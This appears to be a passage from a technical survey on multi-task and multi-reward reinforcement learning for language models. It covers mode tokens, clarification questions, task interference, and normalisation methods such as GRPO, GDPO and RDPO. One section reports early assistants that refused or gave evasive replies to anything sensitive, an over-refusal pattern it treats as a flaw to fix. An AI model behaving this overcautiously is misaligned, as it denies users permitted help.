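Developers can supply the missing label as text. T5's prefixes did this, as did the questions that McCann and colleagues attached to each passage. Chat models usually have a system prompt, which is text from the developer that precedes the user's message. "The fall of Rome" becomes part of a different prompt when it follows a system prompt for a history tutor than when it follows one for a poetry website, so the separability argument applies again. The model still has to learn to use the difference, for example from training data that pairs the same user message with several system prompts.

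Mode tokens are shorter labels that the software inserts. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes how they work in Qwen3. When a developer turns thinking off, the chat template begins the model's turn with an empty reasoning block, and the model has learned to answer directly after such a block. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) tests adding stronger instructions to a switch like this. They range from asking the model to skip the explanation to starting the answer for it, so that it only has to fill in the result.

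Several current models offer a range of effort levels. According to *Exstill* (2026), Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 have three, and raising DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's setting from 25 to 100 lifts its average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, while using about 2.5 times as many output tokens. Such labels change behaviour, but they cover only the choices that developers anticipated. A model can't tell from an effort level whether the user wants a poem.

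### Asking the user

When the prompt has no task label, the model can ask which task the user means, so the table needs a fourth response, "Would you like an explanation or a poem?" If the user replies, the model can then earn a reward of 1, minus a penalty $c$ for the delay and annoyance. Asking scores higher than the verse explanation whenever $c$ is below 0.30. When the prompt is clear, asking only lowers the reward. The reward has to cover the whole exchange, because training on single responses teaches the model never to ask, since the question itself is neither a good answer nor a good poem.

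Models from before this kind of training rarely asked for clarification, even when they could recognise the ambiguity. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which had several valid readings. For example, "Who played Annie?" has a different answer for each film version. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly flagged 60–80% of the ambiguous ones, though they also flagged many clear ones. When given the questions without being asked about ambiguity, the models typically answered more than 95% of the time. The models that asked for clarification most often did so on about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie attribute this to rewards that favour answers over expressions of uncertainty, which fits the argument above, but they did not test this by training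 a model.

A model that is allowed to ask for clarification can still ask at the wrong times. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), which studies dialogues where a phrase may refer to more than one thing, a model not trained for this task asked on 51.9% of the episodes that needed no question and failed to ask on 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. Its reward was 0.486, compared with 0.584 when it always answered. A policy trained to decide when to ask did so on every ambiguous episode and no others, and its reward was 0.938.

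In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model to ask for clarification when a question about a financial table was ambiguous. For example, a user might ask for an amount without saying whether they mean 2018 or 2019. Besides the reward for the final answer, the model gained 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question and lost 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one. The model also earned more reward the more the user's reply raised the probability that a frozen model assigned to the correct answer, which discouraged vague questions.

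| Method | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | Answer score (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to choose | 33% | 41% | 0.481 |
| SFT only | 0% | 0% | 0.581 |
| SFT, then RL | 87% | 26% | 0.795 |

The RL-trained model still asked for clarification on about a quarter of the clear questions, which could irritate real users. The training also needed labels saying which questions were ambiguous, and GPT-4o, which was given the intended meaning, played the user. Labels and intended meanings would be harder to supply for open-ended requests such as "The fall of Rome".

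### Clear prompts and shared parameters

The second assumption, that the policy can be any function of the prompt, is false for every real model. A lookup table with a separate row for each prompt would satisfy it, but training would not improve the table's outputs for prompts missing from the training data. Language models can generalise to new prompts because they use the same parameters for every prompt, but this also means that training on one task can interfere with performance on another.

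In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) work out when sharing forces a trade-off in a simple linear network. The network has $k$ regression tasks, a separate head for each and a shared layer of width $q$, which passes on $q$ numbers about each input. If $q \geq k$, all the tasks can reach their optima at once, and any positive task weights lead there. If $q < k$ and no task's ideal predictions are a combination of the others', the tasks cannot all reach their optima at once. For example, if one task depends on a text's length and another on its mood, a layer that passes on a single number can carry the length, the mood or some blend, and the task weights determine which.

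Hu and colleagues note that the favourable case extends to any wide enough network. Their result covers only how well the network fits its training examples, so it doesn't guarantee good answers to new prompts, and it gives no width threshold for a language model. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) found that larger models often benefit more from joint training, as the theory suggests. FLAN's smaller versions, which got worse at unfamiliar tasks after instruction training, fit the same pattern.

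Tasks can also interfere in a network with enough capacity for all of them, if training stops early. For example, suppose a model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and only decides whether to write in verse. Its probability of verse is $\sigma(2a+b)$ for a poem request and $\sigma(2a-b)$ for a factual question, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability. The reward is 1 for answering the poem request in verse and 1 for answering the question in prose. If $a$ stays at 0 and $b$ is large, the model nearly always does both, so it has enough capacity for the two tasks.

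Training starts with both parameters at 0. The poem's gradient points along $(2, 1)$ and the question's along $(-2, 1)$, which is a case of gradient conflict. With equal weights, the gradients sum to $(0, 2)$ and both tasks improve. If poems have double weight, the sum is $(2, 3)$. A step of $(2, 3)$ raises $2a-b$ by $2 \times 2 - 3 = 1$, so the model becomes more likely to answer the factual question in verse. As the poem's probability approaches 1, its gradient shrinks and the model's answers to the question improve. If the run ends before then, the model is worse at the question than when training began, even though both prompts were clear and the network could have handled both.

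A prompt that is clear to a person may also be unclear to a policy that has seen too little training data. Jiang, Marangola and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Driven Exploration*, told a robot policy to "close the microwave". The robot picked up a mug and carried it towards the microwave, much as in a training task that involved putting a mug inside and closing the door. When they changed the instruction to "push on the microwave door until it shuts", the policy succeeded with the same parameters. It had apparently not learned to distinguish the original instruction from a more familiar one.

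### A test of the text interface

These arguments don't settle whether a shared text interface makes interference worse than separate output heads do. Mueller, Andrews and Dredze (2022) tested this with three versions of T5 in *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?* The first had a shared encoder, which reads the input, and a separate head for each task. The second replaced each head with its own text decoder, which writes the answer as words. The third shared a single decoder across all tasks, so only the prompt identified the task. They trained the versions on eight language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark and, separately, on nine of the Decathlon's ten tasks. For comparison, they also trained models on each task alone.

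The table gives the change in score from training alone to training together, for six of the tasks.

| Task | Separate heads | Shared text decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | −5.9 | −1.2 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | −2.1 | −1.6 |
| The same question, with different data (RTE) | +3.7 | +9.1 |
| English–German translation | −1.8 | −1.3 |
| Writing database queries | −3.0 | −2.1 |
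| Relation extraction | +10.9 | +11.9 |

Joint training changed 16 of the 18 test scores in the same direction for both versions. The tasks' gradients in the encoder also differed in direction to a similar degree in both. The text interface therefore neither caused most of the interference between tasks nor removed it. The choice of tasks to combine mattered more than how the model produced its answers. The version with a separate text decoder for each task usually did worse than the fully shared one, so giving tasks more parameters of their own did not reliably help.

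Mueller and colleagues then varied the labels on the GLUE tasks. The score for rating the similarity of two sentences was 48.2 without any label and 67.9 with a fixed marker that named the task. Several GLUE tasks present a pair of sentences, and the model can't tell from the pair alone whether to rate their similarity or decide whether one follows from the other. The sentiment analysis score barely changed, from 90.3 to 90.7, probably because the model can recognize the task from the film review itself.

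Replacing the fixed markers with several natural wordings per task lowered most scores slightly, with the similarity score falling to 66.3. Varied wordings had improved T0's performance on unfamiliar tasks, so the better choice may depend on whether users will phrase requests in their own way. Nine tasks may also be too few for a model to learn what the wordings have in common. Accuracy tended to be lower when different tasks used the same words or letters as class labels.

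The experiment used models that are small by current standards, trained by imitation on English tasks with short, checkable answers. The results are therefore better evidence about the text interface than about today's chat models.

### Labelled modes that still mix

More recent tests use thinking and non-thinking modes, where a label is always present and the same parameters serve both. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 80,000 examples each, one only on long reasoning, one only on direct answers, and one on a labelled mixture of both. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the mixed model scored 86.1% in thinking mode, close to the reasoning specialist's 86.7%. But long reasoning also leaked into its non-thinking mode, where answers averaged 2,971 tokens, compared with 430 for the direct specialist,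 and often contained words such as "wait" that mark a change of mind. These longer answers were also more accurate, at 77.4% against 53.1%.

The mixed model was trained on fewer than half as many direct answers as the direct specialist, which may explain some of the gap. In a smaller run with 20,000 examples, teaching reasoning first and mixing the modes afterwards cut the average length of non-thinking answers from 2,214 tokens to 870. Wang and colleagues suspect that long reasoning examples dominate the updates when a model learns both modes from the start, but they did not test this directly.

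Cao, Zhang and Bloem (2026), in *Fusion Training for Mathematical Generalization in Large Language Models*, held the number of thinking examples at 1,500 and varied the number of non-thinking examples from 375 to 6,000. Adding non-thinking examples tended to lower accuracy in thinking mode, even though the template labelled every example and the two modes used problems of very different difficulty. Since the amount of thinking practice stayed the same, this is fairly direct evidence that clearly labelled tasks can interfere with each other.

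Reinforcement learning can blur the modes for another reason. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO in non-thinking mode only, rewarding correct final answers to mathematics problems. Accuracy on competition problems rose from 17% to 43%, and the average response grew from 2,700 tokens to 7,200. The original model already scored 74% in thinking mode. The researchers then took the small part of the trained model's internal activity that best separated the two modes and restored it to its original values, which removed 75% of the improvement. Most of the gain therefore came from reasoning that the model could already do in thinking mode.

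The separability argument predicts this result, because training rewarded "non-thinking" answers for correctness and did not penalise length. Apart from the effect of a small KL penalty, the best policy under that reward reasons at length in both modes. A label can keep two behaviours apart only if training also rewards them differently. According to *Thinking Leakage* (2026), a separate study of the same effect, some developers have therefore capped the length of non-thinking responses during training.

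*Path-Lock Expert* (2026) proposes separating the modes inside the network. The control token selects a path once, and the model keeps to that path in every layer and for every token of the response. The control token therefore determines which parameters the model uses, as the task label did with the old task-specific heads.

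## Several rewards for the same answer

A label or a separate path through the network can keep two tasks apart, but neither helps when two criteria apply to the same answer. A good summary of the bridge article is short and covers the important facts. Each extra fact makes it longer, so a summary can improve on one criterion by getting worse on the other. Discussions of multi-task training often include this problem because both involve several rewards. However, even an ideal model that could do every task well would still have to trade coverage against length within a single summary.

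### Tasks and criteria

When every prompt belongs to one task, an unlimited policy, meaning one that can treat every prompt separately, can do as well as possible on all the tasks at once. With several criteria, the quantity to maximise for a single prompt contains several rewards for the same response:

$$\sum_o \pi(o\mid q)\,\big[w_1 R_1(q,o) + \dots + w_K R_K(q,o)\big].$$

Sometimes one response is best on every criterion. "Canberra" is both correct and brief, so the weights on those criteria don't matter. For the summary, the best response depends on the weights, and more capacity or training can't remove the need to choose them.

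A user who asks for a summary wants both coverage and brevity, so the request isn't missing a label the way the ambiguous prompt "The fall of Rome" is. A label could at most indicate how much each criterion matters to this user.

### Pareto-optimal policies and weighted sums

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does at least as well on every reward and better on at least one. These policies make up the Pareto front. Moving from one point on the front to another always lowers at least one reward.

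Developers usually pick a policy by maximising a weighted sum $w_1J_1+\dots+w_KJ_K$, where $J_k$ is the policy's average on reward $k$. If the weights are positive, the result is Pareto-optimal, because a policy that scored higher on one reward and no lower on the others would have a higher sum. If the policy is unrestricted and there is no KL penalty, every Pareto-optimal policy also maximises the sum for some set of weights.

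A weighted sum of averages can still hide what individual users get. Here are invented scores for three summaries of the article.

| Summary | Coverage | Brevity | Equally weighted sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | **0.25** |
| Very short | 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

The medium summary never has the highest weighted sum. If coverage has weight $w$ and brevity $1-w$, the long summary scores $0.1+0.9w$ and the very short one $1-0.9w$, and at least one of them scores 0.55 or more. A policy that chooses between the two extremes by a coin flip averages 0.55 on both criteria, so it scores higher than a policy that always writes the medium summary, but it never gives a reader a balanced summary. A developer who wants each summary to be acceptable on both criteria needs another rule, such as multiplying the rewards or setting a minimum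 for one of them.

The total can also stay level during training while one criterion improves and another gets worse, so developers have to track each reward separately.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness

The best-known pair of competing criteria, helpfulness and harmlessness, comes from chat assistants. The two conflict when a user asks for help with something harmful, such as robbing a bank, and an assistant that avoided all harm by refusing every request would be useless. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic collected separate preference data for each criterion. For helpfulness, paid crowdworkers asked a model for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful of two responses. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful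 response. The first round produced 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

Reward models trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing about harm would score near chance, but these models had learned to prefer the wrong response, because one dataset rewarded traits that the other penalized.

The conflict also appeared in the policies. Early versions gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. "I can't answer that" probably scores very well on a hostile prompt, and learning when to say it is easier than learning to be helpful. The data made this worse because crowdworkers had picked the more harmful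 response. The model learned from the comparisons what to avoid, but saw few examples of an excellent reply, such as one that explains why a request is dangerous and tries to talk the user out of it.

Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during RL partly solved the problem. Reward models trained on both datasets also learned to favour help where it was appropriate and polite refusal where it was not. Larger reward models, up to 52 billion parameters, did better on both kinds of comparison at once and were less sensitive to the ratio of the two datasets.

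The role of size makes sense, because much of this conflict was between tasks. The helpfulness data came mostly from ordinary requests and the harmlessness data from hostile ones, so a model that could tell them apart could satisfy both criteria. The criteria still conflict on prompts where both apply and favor different responses. *Safe RLHF* (2023) isolates this conflict by having annotators rank the same two responses once for each criterion. When the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, the more complete response ranks higher on helpfulness and lower on harmlessness.

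If a model starts well short of the Pareto front, both criteria can improve together. Anthropic (2023) reported such a gain from Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model with a written list of principles. In comparisons, crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant both more helpful and more harmless than one trained by standard methods. It was also less evasive and often explained its refusals.

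Small reward models still show the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 of them on Anthropic's data, some on helpfulness, some on harmlessness and some on both. On an easy set of chat comparisons, the mixed models scored 88%, about the same as the helpfulness-only models. On one set designed to catch models that reward superficial helpfulness, the harmlessness-only models scored 74%, but the mixed models scored 21%, about as low as the helpfulness-only models at 23%.

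Across the helpfulness tests, the mixed models got right only 57% of the items that at least one specialist got right. That measure is harsh, because when two specialists disagree about a pair of responses, one of them must be right. More direct evidence comes from inside the networks, where nearly half of the neurons most active for one criterion were also among the most active for the other. Tanwar and Atanasova copied the activity of these shared neurons from a specialist into a mixed model, and found that activity from the helpfulness specialist moved its scores in the opposite direction to activity from the harmlessness specialist. The models came from the SmolLM2 and GPT-2 families and were far smaller than Anthropic's largest, so the result fits the earlier finding that the conflict is weaker in larger models.

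### Normalising each reward first

When a response has several rewards, developers commonly add them up and apply GRPO to the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, showed that this loses information. Suppose the model samples two responses, and each gets 0 or 1 for correctness and 0 or 1 for format. If the totals are 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are −1 and +1. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean and standard deviation are both 1 and the advantages are again −1 and +1, so a response that passes both checks gets the same advantage as one that passes only one.

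Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) normalises each reward within the group and only then adds them:

$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}{\text{std}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}.$$

| Total rewards | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |
| 0 and 2 | −1 and +1 | −2 and +2 |

The paper's figures are 0.71 and 1.41 rather than 1 and 2 because it uses a slightly different standard deviation, but the second is still twice the first. GDPO then normalises the sums across the whole batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Without that step, training occasionally failed to converge.

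GDPO doesn't recover every distinction that GRPO loses. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two of three responses pass only the first check and the third passes only the second. All the totals are 1, so GRPO provides no training signal. GDPO doesn't provide one either when the rewards have equal weights, because the two normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel when added. Liu and colleagues, however, present this as a group where GDPO still provides a signal.

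They first tested GDPO on tool calling, in which a model writes structured requests to outside software. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. A version of GRPO that skips the division by the standard deviation had 29.3% accuracy and never learned the format. With a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO led by 1.7 points on accuracy and 0.6 on format.

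The rewards conflicted more sharply in the mathematics experiments, where one was for a correct answer and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, followed by the share of responses over the limit in brackets.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
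| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

GDPO beat GRPO on both accuracy and length for all three models, but training for shorter responses still left each model less accurate than before. On easier problems, accuracy did not always fall. On the MATH benchmark, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 84.3% to 86.2%, while its share of overlong responses fell from 35.0% to 0.8%.

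### When weights don't set priorities

A developer who cares more about correctness might lower the weight on length. Liu and colleagues tried this with the 7-billion-parameter model and found that cutting the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often responses ran over the limit. The effect was clear only at 0.25. Staying within a length limit is much easier to learn than mathematics. In their runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both methods reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, and correctness fell during those steps.

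Making the length reward conditional on a correct answer worked better than changing its weight. The model could no longer earn the reward with short wrong answers. With GDPO and the conditional reward, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 57.7% on AIME, up from 55.4% before training, and 12.3% of its responses were too long. With GRPO and the same reward, it reached 53.3%, and 29.2% were too long. Lowering the weight on the conditional reward made responses steadily longer, as expected.

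Other groups' results for GDPO are less consistent. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) compared GDPO with GRPO on tool calling, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and small batches. The scores below measure accuracy on prompts not used in training, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rewards | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and format | 0.479 | 0.474 |
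| The same plus length | 0.397 | 0.446 |
| The same plus structure | 0.519 | 0.516 |

GDPO beat GRPO by a sizeable margin only with three rewards, and GRPO's results in that setting varied widely between runs. The four-reward scores come from two runs per method.

Olaleye and colleagues also worked out what GDPO maximises. GDPO divides reward $k$ by its standard deviation $\sigma_k(q)$ on prompt $q$, which changes the reward's weight on that prompt from $w_k$ to $w_k/\sigma_k(q)$. If four summaries are nearly the same length, GDPO scales up the small differences in length until they count as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. If a developer sets the weight on length to 0.3, the effective weight therefore varies from prompt to prompt.

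### Rewards that overlap

Correlation between rewards also distorts the effect of their weights. Suppose accuracy has weight 1 and length has weight 0.3, both rewards are normalised to unit variance, and their correlation is 0.8. The covariance between the total and each reward measures how closely the total follows that reward. It is $1 + 0.3\times0.8 = 1.24$ for accuracy and $0.3 + 1\times0.8 = 1.1$ for length. The total therefore follows both almost equally, even though accuracy has more than three times the weight. Conditional rewards are often correlated in this way because a wrong answer loses both rewards at once.

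Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization (RDPO) tries to correct for this. Bai, Liu and colleagues developed it at the Chinese company Meituan for a run that combined both kinds of conflict (*Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, 2026). The run mixed mathematics, coding, instruction following and general writing, and scored each response on two or three criteria. Writing, for example, had a reward model, a rubric and a length reward.

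One of RDPO's two changes to GDPO is to replace the usual normalisation with one based on the order of the scores. It sorts a group's scores, takes the gap between each neighbouring pair and shrinks large gaps with a logarithm. It then spaces the responses between 0 and 1 in proportion to the gaps and converts each position to the matching value on a bell curve. This prevents a response with an extreme score from receiving most of the group's advantage, as a single success among many failures does in GRPO.

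The other change is whitening, which transforms the normalised rewards so that they are no longer correlated. If $A$ is the list of normalised rewards for a response and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, RDPO adds up the entries of $\Sigma^{-1/2}A$. For two rewards with equal variance and correlation $\rho$, the sum works out as

$$\frac{A_1 + A_2}{\sqrt{1+\rho}}.$$

With two rewards, whitening gives the ordinary sum divided by a constant, so it doesn't change which responses in a group do better. It only shrinks the advantages of tasks whose rewards overlap, which stops those tasks from taking a larger share of the update. Three of Meituan's four tasks had two rewards, so whitening could change the balance between criteria mainly in general writing, which had three.

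The Meituan team tested RDPO on a small in-house model and then on its large LongCat-Flash model.

| Model and benchmark | Before RL | GRPO | GDPO | RDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, instruction following | 72.6 | 76.5 | 78.6 | 83.6 |
| Small, creative writing | 30.1 | 26.1 | 24.0 | 21.5 |
| LongCat-Flash, instruction following | 86.1 | 89.5 | not run | 90.4 |
| LongCat-Flash, creative writing | 70.6 | 82.5 | not run | 89.0 |

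On the small model, RDPO scored best on six of seven benchmarks and worst on creative writing, where every method scored below the model without RL. On the large model, creative writing improved a great deal, but GRPO scored slightly higher than RDPO on one set of science questions and one of the coding tests. There was no GDPO run on the large model, so it is unclear how much of the gain over GRPO came from RDPO's additions and how much from normalising each reward separately.

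Whitening is riskier when the rewards have different weights. For weights $a > b$, Olaleye and colleagues proved that whitening gives the reward weighted $b$ a negative weight once the correlation exceeds $2ab/(a^2+b^2)$, so training pushes that reward down. With weights of 1 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.55. They observed this reversal on school mathematics problems, where a conditional format reward was almost a copy of the accuracy reward. The average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising. RDPO avoids this for pairs of rewards by weighting them equally, but a developer who wants unequal priorities can't assume that whitening will preserve them.

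### Choosing the weights at run time

All these methods fix the balance between criteria before training, but different users may want different balances. In 2024, researchers at Google introduced Conditional Language Policy (CLP), which takes the weight of each criterion as an input each time the model runs. During training, CLP draws random weights, adjusts the model based on them and uses the same weights to add up the scores for its responses. A single model can then write a fuller or more concise summary on request. In tests on two summarisation datasets, CLP offered better trade-offs than earlier methods.

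CLP treats each choice of weights for the criteria as a separate task, labelled by those weights, with its own best response. The criteria still conflict, but the user can decide how to trade them off. One set of parameters must learn the whole range of trade-offs.

Another approach trains a policy for each reward and combines the policies when they generate text. It relies on the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies the reference model's probability by $e^{R/\beta}$. If $R$ is a weighted sum of rewards, the exponential becomes a product with one factor per reward. The best policy for the combined reward is therefore

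$$\pi^*(o\mid q) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(o\mid q)\prod_{k=1}^{K}\left(\frac{\pi_k(o\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o\mid q)}\right)^{\alpha_k},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the best policy for reward $k$ alone and $\alpha_k$ is that reward's weight. For example, if the coverage policy makes a summary twice as likely as the reference model does, and the brevity policy makes it half as likely, weights of 1 and 1 cancel the two changes before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

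*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, July 2026) builds its method, PRISM, on this idea. PRISM trains one positive policy for each reward and a single negative policy that learns to produce responses that fail on any criterion. To choose each token, it takes a weighted sum of the positive policies' scores for every possible next token and subtracts a multiple of the negative policy's scores. All the policies use the same language model, and a short learned prefix determines which policy the model acts as.

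PRISM was tested on science questions with small models. The overall score is the average of format, accuracy and the share of answers that satisfy both.

| Model | Best earlier method | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 45.0 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 63.3 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 68.7 | 69.3 |

The paper reports 71.3 for PRISM on the middle model, but one of the averages behind that figure doesn't match the columns it was calculated from. Correcting it reduces the gain from 8 points to about 2.6. Most of the large gain on the first model came from better formatting. On the harder test set, correct formatting rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy rose only from 31% to 33%.

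The weights worked as controls in a tool-calling test with rewards for correctness, format and length. Giving a policy the largest weight always produced the best result on that policy's criterion. But the positive policies all update the same parameters, so their gradients can still interfere. Replacing them with one shared positive policy lowered tool-calling accuracy from 36.2% to 34.4%, which suggests that separating them made a modest difference. The amount of computation also grows with the number of criteria. With three rewards, four versions of the model have to process every token.

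### Predicting a policy without training it

Developers who already have policies trained on separate rewards can also use the product formula to estimate what RL on a new reward would produce, without doing the training run. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) fits the weights $\alpha_k$ to a small set of responses scored with the new reward. The method calculates how much more likely each existing policy makes each response than the reference model does, then uses regression to find the weights that best predict the scores from these changes in likelihood.

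To check the predictions, they ran the RL that PoEM is meant to replace. For combinations of correctness and length rewards on mathematics problems, PoEM's accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of the trained policy's, and its average response length was within 15 tokens. The closest single policy was off by up to 10 points or 88 tokens. With policies trained on reward models, PoEM recovered 78% to 108% of the reward gained by RL. When the existing policies had learned from fixed pairs of responses instead of their own attempts, PoEM earned a similar reward, but in 19 of 32 combinations its behaviour was no closer to the trained policy's than the untrained reference model's was.

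PoEM sometimes works for rewards that are not combinations of the old ones. Hamidieh and colleagues trained 20 policies on different automatic rewards and found that the changes in the policies' behaviour varied along about half as many directions as the rewards. A new reward may therefore push the model in a direction that existing policies already cover. They estimate this in advance with a coverage score, which measures how well the regression predicts the new reward on responses not used to fit it. They counted a prediction as failed if it recovered less than half of RL's gain and ended up no closer to the trained policy than the reference model was. Of the 23 predictions with high coverage, 3 failed, compared with 15 of the 27 with low coverage.

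Most of these experiments used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. The formula is exact for whole responses and policies that RL has fully optimised, but PoEM combines imperfect policies one token at a time, and it has to run every policy it combines. Hamidieh and colleagues changed the rewards but kept the training prompts the same, so they tested combinations of criteria, not tasks. It is not yet known whether a policy trained on poems would combine equally well with one trained on mathematics problems.

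## When one task dominates training

Requests for poems and factual questions are separate prompts, so no answer has to give up reward on one task to gain it on the other. But the two tasks share parameters, and each update adds their gradients together, so the larger gradient can make up most of the update even when the two do not oppose each other.

Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradient is $(10, 0)$ for factual questions and $(0, 1)$ for poems. The inner product is zero, so a step that helps one task doesn't harm the other. But the factual questions can still slow learning on the poems, because developers limit the size of each step. They cap the length of the gradient, or they choose a learning rate (the number that multiplies every gradient) low enough for the task with the largest gradients to train stably. If they scale the sum $(10, 1)$ down to length 1, the poems' parameter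 moves by 0.10, compared with 0.71 if the two gradients had equal length. The model therefore learns the poems about a seventh as fast.

A task's share of the update depends on how many prompts it supplies, how many of those prompts produce a nonzero advantage, how large those advantages are, and how large a gradient a given advantage produces. Developers can set the number of prompts directly, but the other three emerge during training.

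### Reward scale

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on score differences, so a reward model can add a different constant $c(q)$ to its scores for each prompt $q$ and fit the data equally well. For example, it could score every poem about frost near 3 and every poem about rain near 300.

The gap between two responses to the same prompt does have a meaning. If a share $p$ of judges prefer response A to response B, the Bradley–Terry formula gives

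$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Suppose 95% of judges prefer the better of two answers to a factual question, but only 60% prefer the better of two poems. The table shows the advantages if the model samples only those two responses to each prompt.

| Prompt | Agreement | Score gap | Advantages after subtracting the mean | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question | 95% | 2.94 | ±1.47 | ±1 |
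| Poem | 60% | 0.41 | ±0.20 | ±1 |

Subtracting the group's mean removes the arbitrary constant $c(q)$, but the question's advantages are still about seven times as large as the poem's. That ratio reflects how much judges agree, not how much a better response matters to the user, since people may care a great deal about poems and still disagree about which is better.

Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Perfect Blend*, addressed this at Meta by comparing each response with a baseline response $\bar o$ to the same prompt:

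$$R_{\text{calib}}(q,o) = \sigma\big(r(q,o) - r(q,\bar o)\big).$$

The result estimates the probability that a judge would prefer the new response to the baseline. If the baseline is the weaker response in each pair above, the better answer scores 0.95 and the better poem 0.60. Every reward lies between 0 and 1, so one extreme score can't dominate an update. However, the rewards are only as comparable as the baselines. If the baseline poems are bad, nearly every new poem scores close to 1, and the differences between their scores shrink.

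### What GRPO's normalisation repairs

GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives both prompts in the table advantages of ±1. This corrects for the difference in units, but it also scales up the small difference in reward between two nearly tied poems, much as GDPO scales up small differences in length. If small differences in the reward model's scores for poems are mostly noise, GRPO amplifies that noise.

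The division doesn't make advantages equally large across tasks either. For a reward of 0 or 1 and a success rate $p$, the average size of an advantage in a large group is $2p(1-p)$ without the division and $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ with it. Without the division, advantages on a task with 50% success are therefore 5.3 times as large on average as those on a task with 95% success, and the division reduces this ratio to 2.3.

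Lv, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *GoLongRL*, measured the imbalance that remains in a mixture of nine tasks about long documents. Each task had its own reward, such as an exact match for finding a fact, a ranking score for ordering items, or overlap with a reference text for summaries. They calculated the average size of an advantage for each task. The spread below is the standard deviation of those nine averages divided by their mean, so 0 would mean that all nine were equal.

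| Method | What it divides by | Spread across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | Nothing | 0.54 |
| GRPO | The prompt's standard deviation | 0.34 |
| Task-level normalisation | The task's typical standard deviation | 0.18 |

Dr. GRPO is a variant that omits the division because it inflates the advantages on very easy and very hard prompts. With a single task this can be an improvement, but in a mixture it lets the tasks with the most variable rewards dominate. Lv and colleagues instead use one divisor for all the prompts in a task, the root mean square of their standard deviations:

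$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\sigma_{\text{task}}}, \qquad \sigma_{\text{task}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U}\sigma_u^2}.$$

Here $U$ is the set of the task's prompts and $\sigma_u$ is the standard deviation of the rewards for prompt $u$. This puts the tasks on a similar scale without exaggerating the extreme prompts.

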